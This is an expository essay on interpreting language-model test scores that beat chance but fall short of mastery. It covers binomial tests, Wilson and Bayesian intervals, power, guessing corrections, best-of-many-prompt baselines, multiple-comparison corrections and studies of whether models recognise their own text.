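# Above Chance but Short of Mastery: Interpreting Partial Success in Behavioural Tests of Language Models

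## What lies between guessing and mastery, and how to test for it

A behavioural test of a language model is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the model's replies. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers don't program a model's abilities in one by one, so researchers mostly find out what it can do by testing it. A nearly perfect score on a long and varied test is easy to interpret, but a great many scores are harder because they are better than guessing but well short of reliable success.

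Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 60 right. Guessing would usually produce a lower score, but 40 mistakes is a lot for a model that supposedly has the ability being tested.

An item is one question or scenario in a test. The chance level, here 50, is the expected score of a respondent whose answers carry no information about the right answers. A baseline is the score a result is compared with, usually that of random guessing. But if 60 of the 100 correct answers were "A", a respondent that always wrote "A" would match the model's score, and 50 would be the wrong baseline. The mastery criterion is the score or rule, fixed in advance, by which the tester decides that a test-taker has the ability. If it is 90%, then 60 is a sub-threshold score, meaning one above the chance level but below the mastery criterion.

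A model has a response pattern when its answers depend systematically on some feature of the items, whether or not the tester is interested in that feature. A tendency to pick the longer answer is a response pattern. A capability is a disposition to succeed reliably at a task across the range of conditions that the claim covers, which is much more to attribute to a model. One might therefore make three claims about the 60: that the answers are not random, that they follow the variable the test is about, and that the model can do the task reliably. People easily move from one claim to the next, though the evidence for each is different.

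### What it is for a model to have a capability

The word "capability" causes trouble because people use it both for what a model did on a test and for something more lasting that the test is evidence of. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt to models an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. On their account, a model can do X just when there is some set of background conditions (such as the wording of the prompt and the procedure for picking words from the model's output probabilities) in which, across the questions that call for X, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever that output is best explained as directed at doing X. "Directed at doing X" stands in for trying, and Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models really try to do anything.

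They offer a behavioural check for whether a model's answer is directed at a given task. Suppose a tester asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. The answer counts as directed at addition if it changes when the tester changes one of the numbers, and stays the same when the tester changes only the wording, for instance to "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt begins by telling the model to answer 57 to everything, the answer is still correct, but it stays 57 when the tester replaces 23 with 24, so the model was not adding.

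The same check also detects shortcuts. Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an earlier language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three simple rules about syntax largely explained its success, including one that accepted any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell on examples that researchers wrote so that the rules would give the wrong answer.

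Success also has to be reliable. An imaginary model called UNIFORM, which picks each next piece of text at random whatever the input, has some tiny probability of writing anything a language model might write, but it would be silly to credit it with all those abilities. The reliability required depends on the ability. For a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, even a single success may be unacceptable.

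Harding and Sharadin's protocol has the evaluator discard the outputs that were not directed at the task and judge reliability on the rest. Suppose that 20 of the 100 answers from the model that scored 60 pass this check and are all correct, while the other 80 change when the wording is altered in irrelevant ways. An evaluator who followed the protocol literally would then credit the model with the ability, even though it got 40 items wrong. Harding and Sharadin therefore treat the evidence as weaker the more outputs the evaluator has discarded, and they are wary of ability claims where the model "tries" only on a narrow range of questions. The evaluator should probably conclude only that the model has a capability for some narrower class of question, provided that someone can say what the class is.

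The paper that proposes the check acknowledges two limits. The check cannot distinguish between two abilities that lead to the same answers under all conditions. And for some tasks, like translation, any change to the input is relevant, so nothing can be held constant.

The account also distinguishes having an ability from showing it, an old distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, while one who knows the material may perform badly because they panic.

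Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are much too quick to infer missing competence from a language model's failures, because a test may also demand things unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. One of their examples is letter-string analogies, puzzles in which the solver takes a change made to one string of letters and applies it to another. Models did well on these but worse when researchers scrambled the order of the alphabet. One group took the drop as evidence that the models lacked general analogical reasoning. Another replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in a list, which the models could not do reliably without tools.

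A model may also have too little computation to work with. Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model on an item in which someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, but has to get larger jars because something is too big. The model had to choose between "jars" and "glow sticks". It preferred "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing, but with more rounds it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer. In some small networks that have learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic, answers memorised earlier in training still interfere with that method.

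Millière and Rathkopf allow a failure to be blamed on a demand only if the demand is conceptually independent of the ability and actually lowers performance. Without these conditions, nobody could ever disprove competence, since there is always some unrelated demand to blame. One can check the second condition by removing the demand and seeing whether the score rises. Until someone has done that for the model with 60 right, "it could do better under fairer conditions" is only a hypothesis about the 40 wrong answers.

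Rewording the questions is an easy way to start. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one paraphrase with the share it gets right in all of them. In some cases the first share exceeded ordinary accuracy by 30 percentage points, which the paper interprets as knowledge that the original wording failed to bring out. That surely explains part of the difference, but part of it will be luck. On two-choice questions luck would outweigh everything else, because a model that guesses at random on five wordings of each question gets at least one right 31 times in 32. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) profiles how accessible each question is across formulations, which avoids choosing between the two extremes. The profiles show differences in reliability between models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy.

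### Testing the score against guessing

None of this matters if the 60 was luck. If a respondent guesses independently on all 100 items, with probability one half of being right on each, its number of right answers follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k right answers is the number of ways to pick k items out of 100, divided by 2 to the power 100. The average is 50, and the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from that average, is the square root of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 5. Sixty is therefore two standard deviations above chance level. The binomial test adds up the probabilities of getting 60, 61 and so on to 100 right, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.028.

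By the usual convention, a p-value under 0.05 is statistically significant, so a score of 60 passes narrowly. The lowest passing score is 59 (p = 0.044), since 58 gives p = 0.067. A tester who had also planned to look for surprisingly low scores would need a two-sided test, which doubles the p-value for 60 to 0.057, so 60 would fail. The calculation also assumes a single test chosen in advance, so it doesn't apply to the best score from twenty prompts.

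A p-value of 0.028 is the probability that a guessing model would score at least this high, not the probability that the model was guessing. Estimating the latter also requires some idea of how common guessers are. Suppose nine in ten of the models a laboratory tests on some task are pure guessers, and the rest have a true success rate of 55%. The guessers score 59 or more about 4.4% of the time, and the better models do so about 24% of the time. Because there are so many more guessers, they produce roughly six in ten of the significant results.

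*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that this inversion is widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training. It also found that people often mistake a significant effect for a large one. A model that gets 5,100 right out of 10,000 is also two standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 0.023, but a model that is right 51% of the time is useless for most purposes.

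It can help to look at the likelihood ratio instead. Sixty right answers out of 100 are about 7.5 times as probable from a respondent with a true rate of 60% as from a guesser, and no other true rate gives a higher ratio. That is decent evidence against guessing, but it should not convince someone who had good reason to think the model couldn't do the task at all.

A confidence interval is more informative than a significance test against 50%, because it tests every possible true rate. The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed score of 0.60 lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p, where the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p)/100. The 1.96 makes it a 95% interval, meaning that if one repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For p = 0.50 the standard deviation is 0.05, so the interval would include 0.50 only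 if the score were within 0.098 of it. The actual distance is 0.100, so the interval just excludes guessing. The full interval runs from 0.502 to 0.691.

For p = 0.90 the allowed distance is 0.059 and the actual distance is 0.30. A model with a true rate of 90% would score 60 or lower about three times in 10^15. Under the conditions of this test, the result therefore rules out 90% mastery very firmly but barely rules out guessing. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is more cautious, runs from 0.497 to 0.697 and so includes the guessing rate.

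What if the model had scored 56, and failed the binomial test? That would tell us less than one might think, because a 100-item test has little power against small effects. Power is the probability that a test comes out significant when there really is an effect of a given size. Suppose one wants 80% power to detect a true rate of 55%, with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The pass mark has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above 0.50, so that guessers rarely reach it, and 0.842 standard deviations below 0.55, so that the better model usually does. With n items the standard deviations are 0.5/√n for the guesser and 0.497/√n for the model. The two distances have to fill the gap of 0.05:

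0.05 × √n = 1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.497 ≈ 1.241

which makes √n about 24.8, and n roughly 620.

With 100 items, the power to detect a model whose true rate is 55% is about 24%. The lowest significant score is 59, so every significant result from such a model overstates its true rate. Even a model with a true rate of 60% would miss significance nearly four times in ten on 100 new items, and reaching 80% power for that model would take about 150 items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating power before running an evaluation, which seems clearly right and takes very little effort.

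### Small tests and scores of zero

Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, also recommends a simpler error bar. It extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed score s, where the standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, with an adjustment for items that come in related groups. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell-shaped normal curve. For 60 out of 100, it gives 0.504 to 0.696, which is close to the Wilson interval.

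The normal approximation breaks down when tests are small or scores are extreme. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position*, a conference paper, that testers should stop using it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. With 9 right out of 10, the normal interval runs from 0.71 to 1.09, past the maximum possible accuracy of 1. With 10 out of 10, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that ten items are enough to determine accuracy exactly. The Wilson intervals for the same scores are 0.60 to 0.98 and 0.72 to 1.

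Bowyer and colleagues drew true accuracies evenly from between 0 and 1, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items from each, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers thousands of times, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

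The Wilson interval did well, and so did a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian calculation starts with a uniform prior, which treats every true rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then updates on the results. After S right answers and F wrong ones, the updated beliefs follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F. For the running example, that is Beta(61, 41), which has 95% of its probability between about 0.50 and 0.69, and 2.3% at or below 0.50. Unlike the p-value, the 2.3% is a probability that the true rate is no better than chance, but it depends on accepting the uniform prior.

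Bowyer and colleagues concede that the normal approximation is fine with thousands of items, but they decline to name a cut-off. For a score of 60 out of 100, the choice of interval changes little. The larger problem is that most papers report no interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers gave any statistics. Arawjo's own simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items lead to the same warning about bootstrap intervals, and the accompanying software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

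Without a confidence interval, chance variation can look like a finding. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, re-examines a widely read paper that gave models many versions of the same 100 school mathematics problems with the numbers changed. The paper treated the variation in scores between versions as noteworthy. One model scored 74% on the original problems and from about 69% to 81% across the versions. But the Wilson interval for 74 out of 100 runs from 65% to 82%, so we should expect variation of this size even if the model's underlying success rate never changed.

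When a model fails every attempt, the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on its true success rate. If that rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Zero successes in 100 attempts is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 3%. Zero in 20 is compatible with a rate of up to about 14 or 15%, which is higher than most people would infer from "it never managed it". In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule, for samples above 30, to bound the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has shown. It also recommends checking how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were. The corresponding concern for a language model is that all 100 attempts may have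 used one bad prompt.

### Different ways to get sixty right

Suppose now that luck is out of the picture and the true rate really is 60%. How much does the model know?

The traditional answer in educational testing is the correction for guessing, which assumes that the test-taker knows some fraction k of the items, gets all of those right, and guesses blindly on the rest. On two-choice items, the expected score is then k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 0.60 gives k = 0.20, meaning that the model "knows" 20 items and guesses on the other 80, getting half of those right. In general, for an observed score s and chance level c, the corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c). Applying this formula to the Wilson interval of 0.502 to 0.691 gives a range from under 1% to 38% known, so the 20% estimate is very imprecise.

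The estimate also depends on the assumption behind it, which people tend to forget once they have the number. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that every interpretation of a test score presupposes some theory of what it means to be capable, and that evaluations of AI systems usually leave the theory unstated. They draw one family of theories, cognitive diagnostic models, from educational measurement. These models give each item a slip probability, which is the chance that someone with all the required skills answers wrongly, and a guess probability, which is the chance that someone who lacks them answers correctly, whether by luck or by a shortcut. The correction for guessing is the special case with no slips and a guess probability of one half. If the model instead slips on 10% of the items it knows, the same 60% score implies that it knows 25% of all items. If it never slips but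 some cue raises the guess probability to 0.55, the score implies that it knows 11%.

The division into known and unknown items may be wrong altogether. A model could have a 60% chance of being right on every item because something in its processing slightly favours the correct answer each time. No item would then be known in the ordinary sense, but the model would have a little information about all of them. The total score cannot distinguish this from 20 known items and 80 guesses, because the averages are identical and the spread is nearly so. From one set of 100 items to another, the total would have a standard deviation of 4.9 if every item had a 60% chance and 4.5 if 20 were known and 80 guessed, a difference too small to notice. Repeated runs on the same items could distinguish the two cases.

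The model may also be using a shortcut. Suppose 40 of the 100 items contain a superficial cue, such as an answer that repeats a word from the question, and the cue points to the right answer in 30 of them. A model that follows the cue on those 40 items and guesses on the other 60 will average 60 correct answers, 30 from the cue and 30 from guessing. The binomial test would correctly reject guessing, but the above-chance score has nothing to do with the ability being tested. Adding more items with the same flaw would only make the p-value smaller. A control condition would help, using matched items on which the cue and the intended ability lead to different answers. Harding and Sharadin's check uses the same idea, and this is how researchers found that BERT was relying on a shortcut.

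These possibilities predict very different results on the next test. A model with 20 known items should keep getting those 20 right. One that slightly favours the correct answer might do much better if many of its answers were combined. One that relies on the cue will drop to chance or below on better items. Jo and Wilson make a related point about item response theory, the statistical framework behind many adaptive exams. Two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates under it, because the estimates depend on which items each one missed.

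### How much evidence mastery needs

On short tests, we need statistics to interpret high scores as well as to tell a weak signal from noise near the bottom of the scale.

Suppose the tester had used ten items and the model had got 9 right, exactly meeting a 90% criterion. With a uniform prior, the posterior distribution for the true rate is Beta(10, 2). The probability that the true rate is at least 90% is 1 − (11 × 0.9^10 × 0.1 + 0.9^11), or about 0.30. So a model that exactly meets the criterion on this ten-item test probably has a true rate below 90%.

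Ramos, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Precision in Measurement of Individualized, Evidence-Based Learning Across Sessions*, raise the same problem for human learners. They write about applied behaviour analysis, a form of therapy in which practitioners teach a skill until the learner meets a mastery criterion such as 8 out of 10, and then move on. They estimate that a learner with 9 out of 10 may reasonably have a true mastery anywhere from 70% to 99%, and one with 7 out of 10 anywhere from 30% to 90%. (A 95% interval from the uniform prior reaches lower for 9 out of 10, to 59%.)

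Ramos and colleagues point out that a learner who only guesses will eventually meet any such mastery criterion if the practitioner keeps testing. On two-choice items, a guesser gets 9 or more out of 10 right about 1% of the time, so the probability of wrongly recording mastery at least once in 100 sessions is about two thirds.

| Score | One-sided p against guessing | Wilson 95% interval | Probability that the true rate is at least 90% (uniform prior) |
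|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.3% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.011 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 30% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.001 | 0.72 to 1 | 69% |
| 60 of 100 | 0.028 | 0.50 to 0.69 | practically 0 |
| 90 of 100 | practically 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 43% |
| 96 of 100 | practically 0 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 98% |

Even a score of 90 out of 100 doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 90%, since the true rate is about as likely to be below that criterion as above it. The lower end of the Wilson interval exceeds 0.90 only when the score is at least 96 out of 100. The rule of three also applies here in reverse. An unbroken run of n successes puts the true rate above 1 − 3/n, so a claim of 90% requires about 30 successes in a row.

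These distinctions matter because a model can beat chance at a task without being good at it. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It gave 54 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) text versions of 13 tasks from cognitive psychology. One was the n-back task, a standard test of working memory. In the 2-back version, the model sees a series of letters and says for each whether it matches the letter two places earlier. For example, if G and V are followed by a lower-case g, the correct answer for the g is MATCH.

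Hou and colleagues wanted to know whether their comparisons with humans would still hold among models that could do each task at least minimally, so they screened the models. A model passed the screen for the 2-back task if it said MATCH at a significantly higher rate when that was right (a hit) than when it was wrong (a false alarm), by a one-sided Fisher test at the 5% level. Fisher's test compares two proportions, while the binomial test compares one proportion with a fixed value. Thirty-two of the 54 models passed.

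Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on matching and non-matching letters, measures how well those 32 did the task. Its chance level is 50% however rare the matches are. Nineteen of the 32 had a balanced accuracy below 0.60. Only three reached 0.80, and all three produce reasoning before they answer. So most of the models that had demonstrably beaten chance were in about the same position as the model with 60 out of 100. Hou and colleagues say that passing a gate does not mean performing well, and they warn that it doesn't establish comprehension either. The Stroop task, for example, asks for the colour label of a word and not the word itself, but its gate uses only items on which word and colour agree, so a model can pass by reading the words.

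The errors on the 2-back task give some idea of what influenced the models' answers. The test includes lures, which are letters that repeat an earlier one at the wrong distance. The rate at which humans said MATCH was 0.367 higher for true matches than for lures, while the average difference across all 54 models was 0.048. The models said MATCH more often to lures than to ordinary non-matching letters, so repetition affected their answers somewhat, but the exact distance, which the task is meant to test, had very little effect. Forgetting cannot be the reason, because the earlier letters stayed visible in the prompt throughout. Hou and colleagues cite previous work in which models failed at n-back because they had misunderstood the task. If that happened here, the low scores provide little evidence about working memory either way.

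## The best of many prompts: few-shot scores on BIG-bench tasks

The binomial test that gave a p-value of 0.028 for 60 right answers out of 100 assumes a single test chosen in advance. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a common workflow in which people try several prompts on the same items and report the best score, even though small fluctuations in the scores can change which prompt comes first. The winning prompt's score is usually partly due to luck, which the ordinary chance level doesn't account for.

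Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, proposed a simple fix called the maximum random baseline. If a tester reports the best score from t prompts, the baseline should be the expected best score from t random guessers. The paper focuses mainly on few-shot prompts, which show the model a few solved examples (demonstrations) before the question. Scores can depend heavily on which demonstrations the prompt contains, so testers have good reason to try many sets.

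### The best of t guessers

Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of the n items right, which is the sum of the binomial probabilities from 0 to k. The best of t guessers gets at most k right only if all t of them do. If they guess independently, this has probability F(k)^t, so the best score is exactly k with probability F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t. The expected best score is then

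E[best] = Σ k × (F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t), for k from 0 to n.

With 100 two-choice items, F(59) is about 0.9716, so the probability that the best of t guessers reaches 60 is 1 − 0.9716^t. This probability rises with t, so a score that looks like decent evidence against guessing can be what one should expect from guessing when t is large.

| Guessers | Probability that the best gets 60 or more | Expected best score | Lowest score with p below 0.05 |
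|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 50 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 64 |
| 200 | 0.997 | 63.6 | 68 |

Yauney and Mimno give 0.575 as the expected accuracy of the best of 10 guessers, slightly below the formula's value. On a test of 1,000 items, the expected best would reach 0.575 only with more than 10,000 guessers.

A score can beat the maximum random baseline, which is the expected best score from guessing, without being statistically significant. The best of 200 guessers gets 64 or more nearly half the time, so a model that scores 64 has beaten the baseline but may still be guessing. The last column of the table uses the p-value for a best score of k, which is the tail probability 1 − F(k − 1)^t.

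### Six small models on sixteen tasks

Yauney and Mimno wanted a setting in which scores would be close to chance. They used three models with about 7 billion parameters and an instruction-tuned counterpart of each, all compressed to 4-bit precision. They tested these models on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a selection from a large collaborative collection of language-model tests, with at most 200 items per task. For each model and task, they tried 200 random choices of one, two and four demonstrations, or fewer if the task had too few items to supply them, and kept the best score for each number of demonstrations.

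That makes 288 best scores, of which 255 beat the ordinary baseline. Of those 255, 56 (22%) did not beat the maximum random baseline. With uncompressed models, the share was 16%. Four tasks accounted for 44 of the 56 scores.

One of the four was the emoji-movie task, in which the model picks the film represented by a string of emoji from five titles. There are 100 items, so one random guesser should get about 20 right, but the best of 200 should get about 32. OLMo's best prompt with four demonstrations scored far above 20% but below the maximum random baseline. Someone who compared the score only with 20% would have concluded, on very little evidence, that the model could identify films from emoji to some extent.

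The stronger baseline also predicted how well the chosen prompts would do on new items. Yauney and Mimno split each task at random, using 75% of the items to choose a prompt and 25% to test it, and repeated this 100 times. Overall, the chosen prompt beat chance on the test items 73% of the time. Among prompts that had beaten the ordinary baseline the figure was 81%, and among those that had beaten the maximum random baseline it was 92%. The price was that the stronger baseline screened out 21% of the prompts that went on to beat chance, compared with 2% for the ordinary one. (These percentages flatter the models somewhat, since guessers often beat chance on a small test set too.)

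The problem is smaller when models do well and testers try few prompts. Yauney and Mimno reanalysed a published study that had tried ten wordings of the instructions on hard BIG-bench tasks, and only 5 of its 152 above-chance results failed to beat the stronger baseline. In another study, with 320 prompt formats and 1,000 items per task, 5 of 51 failed. But readers often can't calculate the stronger baseline themselves. In a random sample of 20 papers on few-shot prompting from a 2023 conference, three reported the best score over several prompts, and only one of those three reported how many times the items had been used.

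### Prompts are not independent guessers

The formula assumes t independent guessers, but here one model answers all t prompts, and it will often give the same answers to two prompts that differ only in their demonstrations. If all 200 prompts led to identical answers, there would be only one score, and the right baseline would be 50 again. For intermediate cases, suppose that success on an item has correlation ρ between any two prompts. By a normal approximation, the expected best of 200 scores on 100 items is then about 50 + 13.7 × √(1 − ρ), which is roughly 60 for a correlation of 0.5 and 54 for a correlation of 0.9.

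Yauney and Mimno's results are good evidence of such dependence. In 33 of the 288 comparisons, even the best prompt failed to beat the ordinary chance level, which would almost never happen with 200 independent guessers. The models presumably gave similar answers whatever demonstrations they saw, perhaps by choosing one label nearly every time.

Correlation between scores reduces the upward bias in the best one, but only slightly unless the correlation is strong. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, simulated 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a test of 3,000 items. The best observed accuracy averaged 91.7% when the classifiers were independent and 91.4% when they were about as similar as leading image-recognition models. The upper end of the 95% range barely moved, because correlation also makes the best score more variable. Much stronger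 correlations shrink the bias far more, and I expect scores from reworded prompts for a single model to be that strongly correlated. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows mathematically that researchers can safely evaluate more models on one test set when the models resemble each other.

The objection is right, but it affects only how we interpret scores that are not significant. When prompts tend to succeed on the same items, the tail probability calculated for independent guessers is too high, so a score that is significant by that calculation is still good evidence against guessing. A score that is not significant might reflect guessing or a weak ability that the calculation was too strict to detect.

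A tester who has kept the model's answers under every prompt can get a fairer baseline by shuffling the answer key. The tester rescores every prompt against the shuffled key, records the best score, and repeats this thousands of times. Shuffling removes any relation between the answers and the items but preserves similarities between the answers from different prompts. If every prompt makes the model answer "A" throughout, the best score is the same after every shuffle, so the original score was no evidence of ability.

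### Held-out items and prompts fixed in advance

Testers can also avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on some items and testing it on others. The final test then uses only one prompt, so the ordinary chance level applies however many prompts they tried earlier. This test also gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen prompt's accuracy, which no adjustment to the baseline can do.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls reusing the tuning data for final results "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". The guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI, suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation.

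Those percentages would be a bad idea on a 100-item test. With 25 final items, the lowest significant score is 18, or 72%, and a prompt with a true success rate of 60% would reach it only about 15% of the time. Splitting the items in half lowers the threshold to 32 out of 50, or 64%, the same percentage that the best of ten prompts must reach on all 100 items. The guide says, though, that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more.

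Held-out items matter more when the prompt search is automatic, because each new prompt depends on how earlier ones scored and t no longer has an obvious value. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of items. With 16 items in that set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

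Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found a smaller effect after searching for prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. Depending on the subject and search method, the best score on the items used to choose the prompt was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value. That reference is an average over the shortlisted prompts with nearly equal weights, so part of the gap is probably a real difference between the best prompt and a typical one. They sensibly average results over many random splits, because the result of a single split depends partly on which items land in which half.

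Fixing one prompt in advance is simpler still and leaves all the items for the test, but the prompt may be a poor one. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published scores of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, with their scores on many alternative prompts. Some published scores were near the top of the range of alternative scores, and others were near the bottom or below the range.

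A bad prompt is especially worrying in a test for dangerous abilities, because a malicious user will not stop at the first prompt. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives this as a reason to search hard for good prompts. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Someone testing for dangerous abilities should therefore search widely and keep enough items back for the final test. If the only question is whether a model beats guessing under ordinary use, a sensible prompt chosen in advance is usually enough.

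### Choosing models, comparisons and subgroups

The formula applies to anything that someone tried and could have reported, including models, tasks, metrics, groups of items, and experimental settings such as the layer and strength at which researchers inject a concept into a model. Møllersen and Holsbø give the example of a contest to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but there is an 18% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent entrants will.

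Public leaderboards are contests of this kind, though the entrants are much better than guessers. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software-engineering tasks, which then listed 173 systems. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, re-ranked the systems on each one, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

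They also checked the size of the effect with held-out items. Across 14 leaderboards, they picked the winner on half the tasks and scored it on the other half. The average gap between the two scores was 2.4 points, and their correction reduced it to 0.7. Halving the number of tasks makes the bias about 1.4 times as large, so the full leaderboards should be less inflated than that. A few points hardly matter for a system that solves most of the tasks, but they could easily explain why a weaker system scores just above chance.

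Testers can easily be misled by subgroup scores, because they may not realize that checking each subgroup amounts to running another test. Suppose a model guesses on 100 two-choice items, ten on each of ten topics. It has a 5.5% chance of getting at least 8 right on any given topic, but a 43% chance of doing so on at least one of the ten. If the tester also tries ten prompts and the guesses are independent, that chance rises to over 99%. A report that the model "shows some ability in geography" would then be almost no evidence of such ability, unless the tester had picked geography beforehand or confirmed the result on new geography questions.

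When all the comparisons matter, one can tighten the threshold for each. The Šidák correction does this by inverting the best-of-t formula. To keep the probability of any false positive at 5% across t independent tests, it requires a p-value below 1 − 0.95^(1/t), about 0.005 for ten tests. Arawjo recommends it for sets of confidence intervals based on fewer than 100 items. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. It remains valid however the tests depend on each other.

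*ProactBench* (2026) examined 36 pairwise correlations between benchmarks across 16 models. One of its own measures correlated significantly with three of six existing benchmarks before correction for multiple comparisons, but with none after Holm's correction. All three correlations remained significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a milder method that limits the expected share of false findings among the positive ones. I think the milder method is reasonable for deciding what to investigate next, but a claim about one particular correlation needs Holm's method or new data.

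The correction must cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the write-up. In an example from *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, nine models ranked by score give eight adjacent pairs but 36 pairs in total. After correction for all 36 comparisons, the score gaps in three of the eight adjacent pairs were not significant.

An outsider can't count comparisons that nobody recorded, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to log the settings they tried and discarded. It also regards preregistration (writing down the plan before collecting data) as best practice. Hu and Tang preregistered their main study, including a prediction that larger selection sets would lead to larger real gains. The prediction held on a question-classification task but not on a school mathematics task. If they had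 been free to choose the task afterwards, they could have reported only the first result.

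## Do models recognise their own text? Scores against the wrong baseline

Testers can pick the wrong baseline even when they have tried only one prompt, for instance by overlooking the score a model would get by always giving the same answer. This has caused confusion in research on self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by other models or people. Developers care about self-recognition partly because they use models to grade models' work, and a grader that recognised its own work might favour it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which studies how well models describe their own behaviour, calls the evidence for self-recognition contested.

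### Picking one's own text from a line-up

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed a model two summaries of the same news article, one of its own and one by another model or a person, and asked which it had written. They asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to the right summary, so guessing would score 0.5. On two sets of 1,000 articles, GPT-4 scored 0.672 and 0.747, GPT-3.5 scored 0.535 and 0.481, and Llama 2 scored 0.514 and 0.505. Averaged over the two sets, all three models exceed 0.5, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 do so by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the evidence of self-recognition comes from GPT-4.

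The length of a summary can change these scores a lot. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to pick whichever summary had more vowels. When they asked it which summary it had written, it scored 0.608 on one set and 0.176 on the other, presumably because it was still picking the longer one.

Laine and colleagues (2024) also had models choose between two texts, an original and a continuation the model had written, so guessing again gives 50%. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the task in a larger set of tests. If the original is by a person, a model can succeed by telling human writing from machine writing, even if it cannot tell which machine wrote a text. That may also have helped the models in the summary task,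 since all three did best against human summaries, and Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of the other two models.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. They had ten models write "security questions" meant to elicit answers that a model could later recognise as its own. Every model answered the questions, then tried to pick its own answer out of two, three or five, where guessing gives 50%, 33% and 20%. On short answers without stock openings or refusals, scores on the two-answer scale ranged from 37% for Command R+ to 67% for Llama 3 70B.

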